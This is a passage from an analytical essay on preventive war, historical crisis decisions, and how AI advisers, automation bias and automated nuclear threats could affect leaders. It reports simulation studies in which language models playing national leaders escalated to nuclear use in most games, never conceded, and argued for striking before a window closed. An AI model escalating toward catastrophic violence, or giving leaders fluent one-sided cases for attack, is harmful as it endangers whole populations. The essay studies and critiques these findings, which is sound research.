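But the standard is easy to meet, since a leader can start from a credible theory and still be badly wrong about whether an army can take a city. Russia's decision also seems a doubtful example of serious deliberation. Several senior officials reportedly learned of the invasion only shortly before it began, and nobody had a chance to examine the military plan at the televised meeting.

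Even if Japan's leaders were rational in 1941, their attack on the United States shows that trade and expected retaliation may not prevent war, because a rational government can attack a much stronger rival when it thinks peace means ruin. If they were not rational, leaders may attack even when peace would be better. American officials needed to know how Japan's leaders saw their alternatives, which they could not have learned by classifying those leaders as rational.

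### Wars without secure nuclear forces

None of these leaders chose to attack a state that could certainly have retaliated with devastating nuclear force. The table shows which nuclear weapons each side had.

| Decision | State considering an attack | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | None | None |
| Japan, 1941 | None | None |
| United States, late 1940s | A small but growing arsenal | None until August 1949 |
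| United States, 1963–64 | A very large arsenal | None until October 1964 |
| Soviet Union, 1969 | A very large arsenal | A small, vulnerable arsenal |
| Egypt, 1973 | None | Probably a small arsenal |
| Russia, 2022 | A very large arsenal | None |

The cases are useful evidence because how leaders judge peace doesn't depend much on the weapons of the time. German and Japanese leaders both treated a forecast of decline as nearly certain, and both let military timetables shorten the time for diplomacy. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence could do the same. The cases are also evidence about trade, since leaders in both 1914 and 2022 accepted heavy economic losses they had some reason to expect.

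Japan's attack in 1941 and the outbreak of war in 1914 are much weaker evidence about retaliation than about trade. Japan's leaders could imagine stopping the war before it reached their own cities, because American forces would first have to cross the Pacific. About three million Japanese died, roughly 4 percent of the population, most of them after the government had lost any realistic hope of winning. A nuclear exchange could kill a larger share within days, and no early victory at sea would postpone it. In 1983 a group of Harvard scholars described a "crystal ball effect". The leaders of 1914 would probably have drawn back if they had seen what Europe would look like in 1918, and nuclear weapons let leaders foresee the destruction of a war almost that clearly.

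A leader who believes that a disarming strike will work, or that a rival won't retaliate for a limited attack, doesn't expect the attack to leave their own country in ruins. Motivated misperception would encourage these beliefs in particular, because a desperate leader would need them to be true.

The closest test of whether a country would attack a nuclear rival that might be unable to retaliate came in 1969, when the Soviet Union chose not to attack China. China had exploded its first bomb only five years earlier and had few ways to deliver one, so Soviet officers could plausibly have argued that a surprise attack would leave it unable to respond. The possibility that a few Chinese weapons would survive may have helped deter Moscow, but so may the prospect of a land war against a country of 800 million people.

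## What AI advisers and automated threats change in a crisis

The leaders in those cases mostly took weeks or months to decide, and relied on other people for intelligence and advice. AI could leave a leader less time to decide, and the evidence could reach the leader through software. These changes would affect the leader's estimates of $p$, $r$ and $Q$ in the inequality, whatever the true values are.

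Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe two ways existing AI could influence a decision to go to war. A government could let a machine respond to some attacks by itself, for example in cyberspace. Or it could use AI to predict what a rival will do and recommend a response, with a human making the final choice. They consider the second use inevitable, partly because AI already helps to collect and analyse intelligence and partly because no government wants to fall behind its rivals.

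### Less time and filtered evidence

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers how faster conventional warfare would affect nuclear decisions. A government that expects to lose a war at machine speed may fear that it won't have time to make a reasoned choice about its nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, or authorise junior officers in advance to fire. People under time pressure also rely more on quick, intuitive judgments. But AI could also give leaders longer to check whether a warning is real, if software recognised missile launches sooner.

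Leaders rely on others to choose which reports they see, and software that does this can reinforce what its operators already believe. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Soviet officials fed it mostly data that confirmed their view of the United States as aggressive. Its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer. The program was primitive, but more advanced software could have made the same mistake from the same data. The AI-assisted report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026 shows that such errors can still reach commanders.

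A president might also receive AI assessments that disagree. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect many of them to build their own AI systems. Disagreement would at least show the president that the evidence is uncertain. If the systems had all learned from the same data, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that today's AI could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Keeping a person in charge does not remove these dangers, because all three affect how that person makes decisions.

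### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgment. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

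It is especially easy to trust a nuclear warning too much, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose software detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of quiet days. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, the chance that missiles are coming after an alarm is only about 0.1 percent. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand, the same alarm would mean about a 50 percent chance. An officer who knew only that the software was 99 percent accurate would believe it both times. Its designers could not measure its accuracy well, because there is almost no record of nuclear attacks and they would have to train it on simulated ones.

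Distrust can be dangerous too. Horowitz expects many technologies to go through three stages, in which people trust them too much, then too little, and finally about as much as their performance warrants. In the second stage, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. He thinks training and experience can shorten the first two stages, and that a little excess distrust of missile warnings might be healthy.

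Horowitz mainly predicts that governments confident in their ability to retaliate will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. Weaker nuclear powers such as North Korea or Pakistan, and autocrats who don't trust their own officers, may find automation more tempting. He acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet. But if he is right, the states that most fear a disarming strike are the most likely to build the kind of "dead hand" Goldstein and Salib describe.

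### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Researchers have also tested how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave when they make the decisions themselves. In 2024 two teams reported that the models of the time tended to escalate in war games, and one team found them more aggressive than human experts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself.

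Each turn went as follows:

1. Both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move.
2. Each announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could be different. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.
3. The program revealed both actions at once. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap.
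4. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating further by accident. The opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

A side won by gaining a large enough territorial lead. Otherwise the game ended at a deadline or after 40 turns. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. The next table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

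| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won | 67% | 33% | 50% |

The tactical figures may be slightly too high because they seem to count every action at or above that level of the scale, including two higher steps that are threats rather than attacks. The models also chose all-out war less often than the table suggests. Only Gemini chose it, in one case, and both of GPT-5.2's cases came from the accident rule.

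No model surrendered or made even a symbolic concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in all games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. Its opponents had often predicted from its earlier restraint that it would not escalate. But the games with deadlines also had more threatening storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

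Two of the scenarios placed a rising power against a declining one, much like the situation in theories of preventive war. In every game that used these scenarios, the models argued for acting before a window of opportunity closed. The model playing the declining power also reasoned that any sign of weakness would invite more challengers.

### How much the rules explain

The prompts explain much of this. One Claude player wrote that its scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", so the argument about a closing window came at least partly from the prompt. In another scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably "survive and dominate". In a third, they were told that defeat meant the end of their regime and that "all options must be considered". All three cases of all-out nuclear war occurred in these last two scenarios.

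The scoring also rewarded nuclear use. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities counted for much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted to make such threats had a reason to use one first. A game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, and a player who struck alone could win. The rules did not reward a settlement.

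In terms of the inequality, the prompts made peace look ruinous and the rules removed most of the expected harm from retaliation. A leader who believed both would attack too, so the results are weak evidence about whether AI would give up on deterrence when retaliation was certain. But the rules did not force anyone to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. The models clearly differ, so a government's choice of model would affect the kind of advice it received.

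### A simpler game of attack and restraint

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) avoids some of these problems by removing nearly all of the story. In each period, two players choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. A player does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Mutual peace is second best, mutual attack is third, and doing nothing while the other attacks is worst. The games stopped after ten periods, but players in the basic version knew only that the number of periods was unknown.

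Chupilkin tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini in four conditions, with 80 games in each.

| Condition | Games that ended in war | Average peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three players | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Players know there are ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Players can send messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

Game theory predicts that cooperation will collapse when players know which period is the last. In period ten, the last one, neither player has a reason to hold back, since there is no future to protect. Both players expect that attack, so they have no reason to hold back in period nine either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. The models' behavior matched this logic only roughly, since perfect reasoners would have attacked immediately. Leaders who expect AI to settle the rivalry between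 their countries by a certain date might reason similarly, but they would not actually know the date, which makes restraint easier.

Chupilkin interprets the higher rate of war with three players as support for the theory that a world with more great powers is less stable. But much of the increase could arise simply because a third player might also attack. If all players were equally and independently likely to attack, a 65 percent rate of war between two players would imply a rate of about 79 percent among three. This comparison is rough because the models differed greatly in how aggressive they were.

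Players could read each other's messages only in later periods, but nearly all the wars began in the first, so the messages themselves can't have prevented many attacks. Most of the drop from 65 to 42.5 percent must have come from telling the players that they would be able to communicate. The players may have expected to build trust, or the word "messages" may just have made the model treat the game as more cooperative. Either way, the result is weak evidence that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would calm a crisis, although there are better reasons to want one.

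### From playing a leader to advising one

The models in these experiments faced no real consequences, and Payne suggests that human restraint in using nuclear weapons may depend partly on fear, which a model might not share. Newer models have also replaced the three he tested. But he found that all three behaved much as earlier models from the same companies had in a different game. Some of the differences between them may therefore persist, though 21 games are too few to establish that.

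War games with human players provide a partial comparison. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2023 study by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, who ran a crisis game with officers, officials and academics from several countries. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that could hack the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. This is much lower than the models' rates, but the models in Payne's game had many more chances to escalate. A group with a 15 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would have an 83 percent chance of using them at least once in eleven turns. Having people play Payne's game with the same rules and prompts would be a much better test, but nobody seems to have done this.

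As Payne says, nobody is proposing to let a language model decide when to use nuclear weapons. But an AI adviser can still matter a great deal. Suppose a president would escalate in 5 percent of crises without AI advice. An adviser recommends escalation in 60 percent of crises, and that recommendation persuades the president one time in ten when they would otherwise have held back. The president then escalates in 5 + (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 100) = 10.7 percent of crises, about twice as often. An adviser as restrained as GPT-5.2 was in the games without deadlines could instead make escalation less frequent.

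The prompt will also matter in a real crisis, because officials will write it. Officials who ask how to stop a rival before its lead in AI becomes permanent have already assumed that it will. Given that kind of assumption in the power-transition games, the models produced fluent arguments that took it as true. Leaders who need to believe that an attack will work could therefore get a persuasive case for one without asking for biased advice. A fairly simple remedy is to have someone else ask the model for the best case against attacking, though a leader who has stopped listening to human critics may not want criticism from a model either.

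### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state could also automate its threats to make them more believable, since a computer would retaliate even where a leader might be reluctant to, unless someone programmed it to hold back. The Soviet Perimeter system was partly automated. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its sensors checked for radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure, but an officer in a bunker still had to decide whether to launch.

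In an earlier example, AI cut the chance of retaliation to 1 percent and raised the chance of victory to 80 percent. War was then worth 60 to the leader and peace 50, so the leader attacked. If the rival builds an automatic system that restores the chance of retaliation to 10 percent, the value of war falls to −30 and the leader is deterred again. But if the system also has a 0.1 percent chance each year of launching by mistake, the risk of an accidental launch over thirty years is about 3 percent. With $N$ at 1,000, that risk lowers the value of peace from 50 to about 20.

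Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried that a state could use such a system to support aggression. They ran experiments with British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of military action to help Estonia. The researchers randomly varied whether the warning was vague, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

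Explicit threats of both kinds were more believable than vague ones and made people more willing to back down. The evidence that automation adds anything is weaker. All three samples gave some support, which the researchers call "somewhat inconsistent". Among the members of Parliament, automation made an explicit threat about 9 percentage points more effective but no more believable. That is odd, because automation is supposed to work by making the threat more believable. Fear of an accident doesn't explain the added effect either, since only the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely.

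*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a *War on the Rocks* article by the same two researchers, summarizes the result as showing that automated threats were both more credible and more effective. The detailed findings justify less confidence. A survey also can't reproduce the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the machine is on and that nobody can switch it off. NATO governments might reasonably suspect that Russian leaders could still override it. Horowitz notes that an outsider can't directly observe how much autonomy a military system has.

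An automated threat could also backfire. Compared with a vague warning, it made the public see Russia as more dangerous and become more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up nuclear weapons. A state that won a crisis with such a threat might therefore face a better-armed opponent in the next one.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have good reasons to avoid automating a nuclear launch. Horowitz points out that leaders dislike limiting their own options, and that armed forces want weapons that are reliable and that they can control. On this view, political leaders will still make the important decisions, and AI will change only the tools they use. Erskine and Miller likewise find very little desire anywhere to fully automate nuclear decisions.

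The agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 followed two earlier commitments to human control:

- **2022:** The United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- **September 2024:** At a summit in Seoul, 61 states supported a non-binding document that calls human control over nuclear use especially crucial.

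According to Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have ruled out giving AI a role in key decisions about nuclear weapons. He does not list Russia, which inherited Perimeter. These promises are not treaties and include no way to check that the countries are keeping them. An independent commission on military AI has proposed legally binding limits.

A government could keep its promise and still rely heavily on AI, because the promises mainly cover the decision to launch. AI may already have chosen the evidence, estimated the rival's intentions and ranked the options that the president sees. Erskine and Miller fear that humans could end up only approving conclusions that nobody in the room can check. They also find that international talks on military AI have concentrated on battlefield weapons and paid little attention to systems that advise leaders on whether to go to war.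 The United Nations began to look beyond autonomous weapons only in December 2024, when the General Assembly asked governments and others for their views on other military uses of AI.

Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on one that the United States and the Soviet Union made for their navies. Each side would share information about the systems it deployed, so that the other would be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. This would require little trust, because neither government wants an accidental war. A ban on automatic nuclear launch systems would be harder to negotiate, because the states least sure of their ability to retaliate have the most to gain from them.
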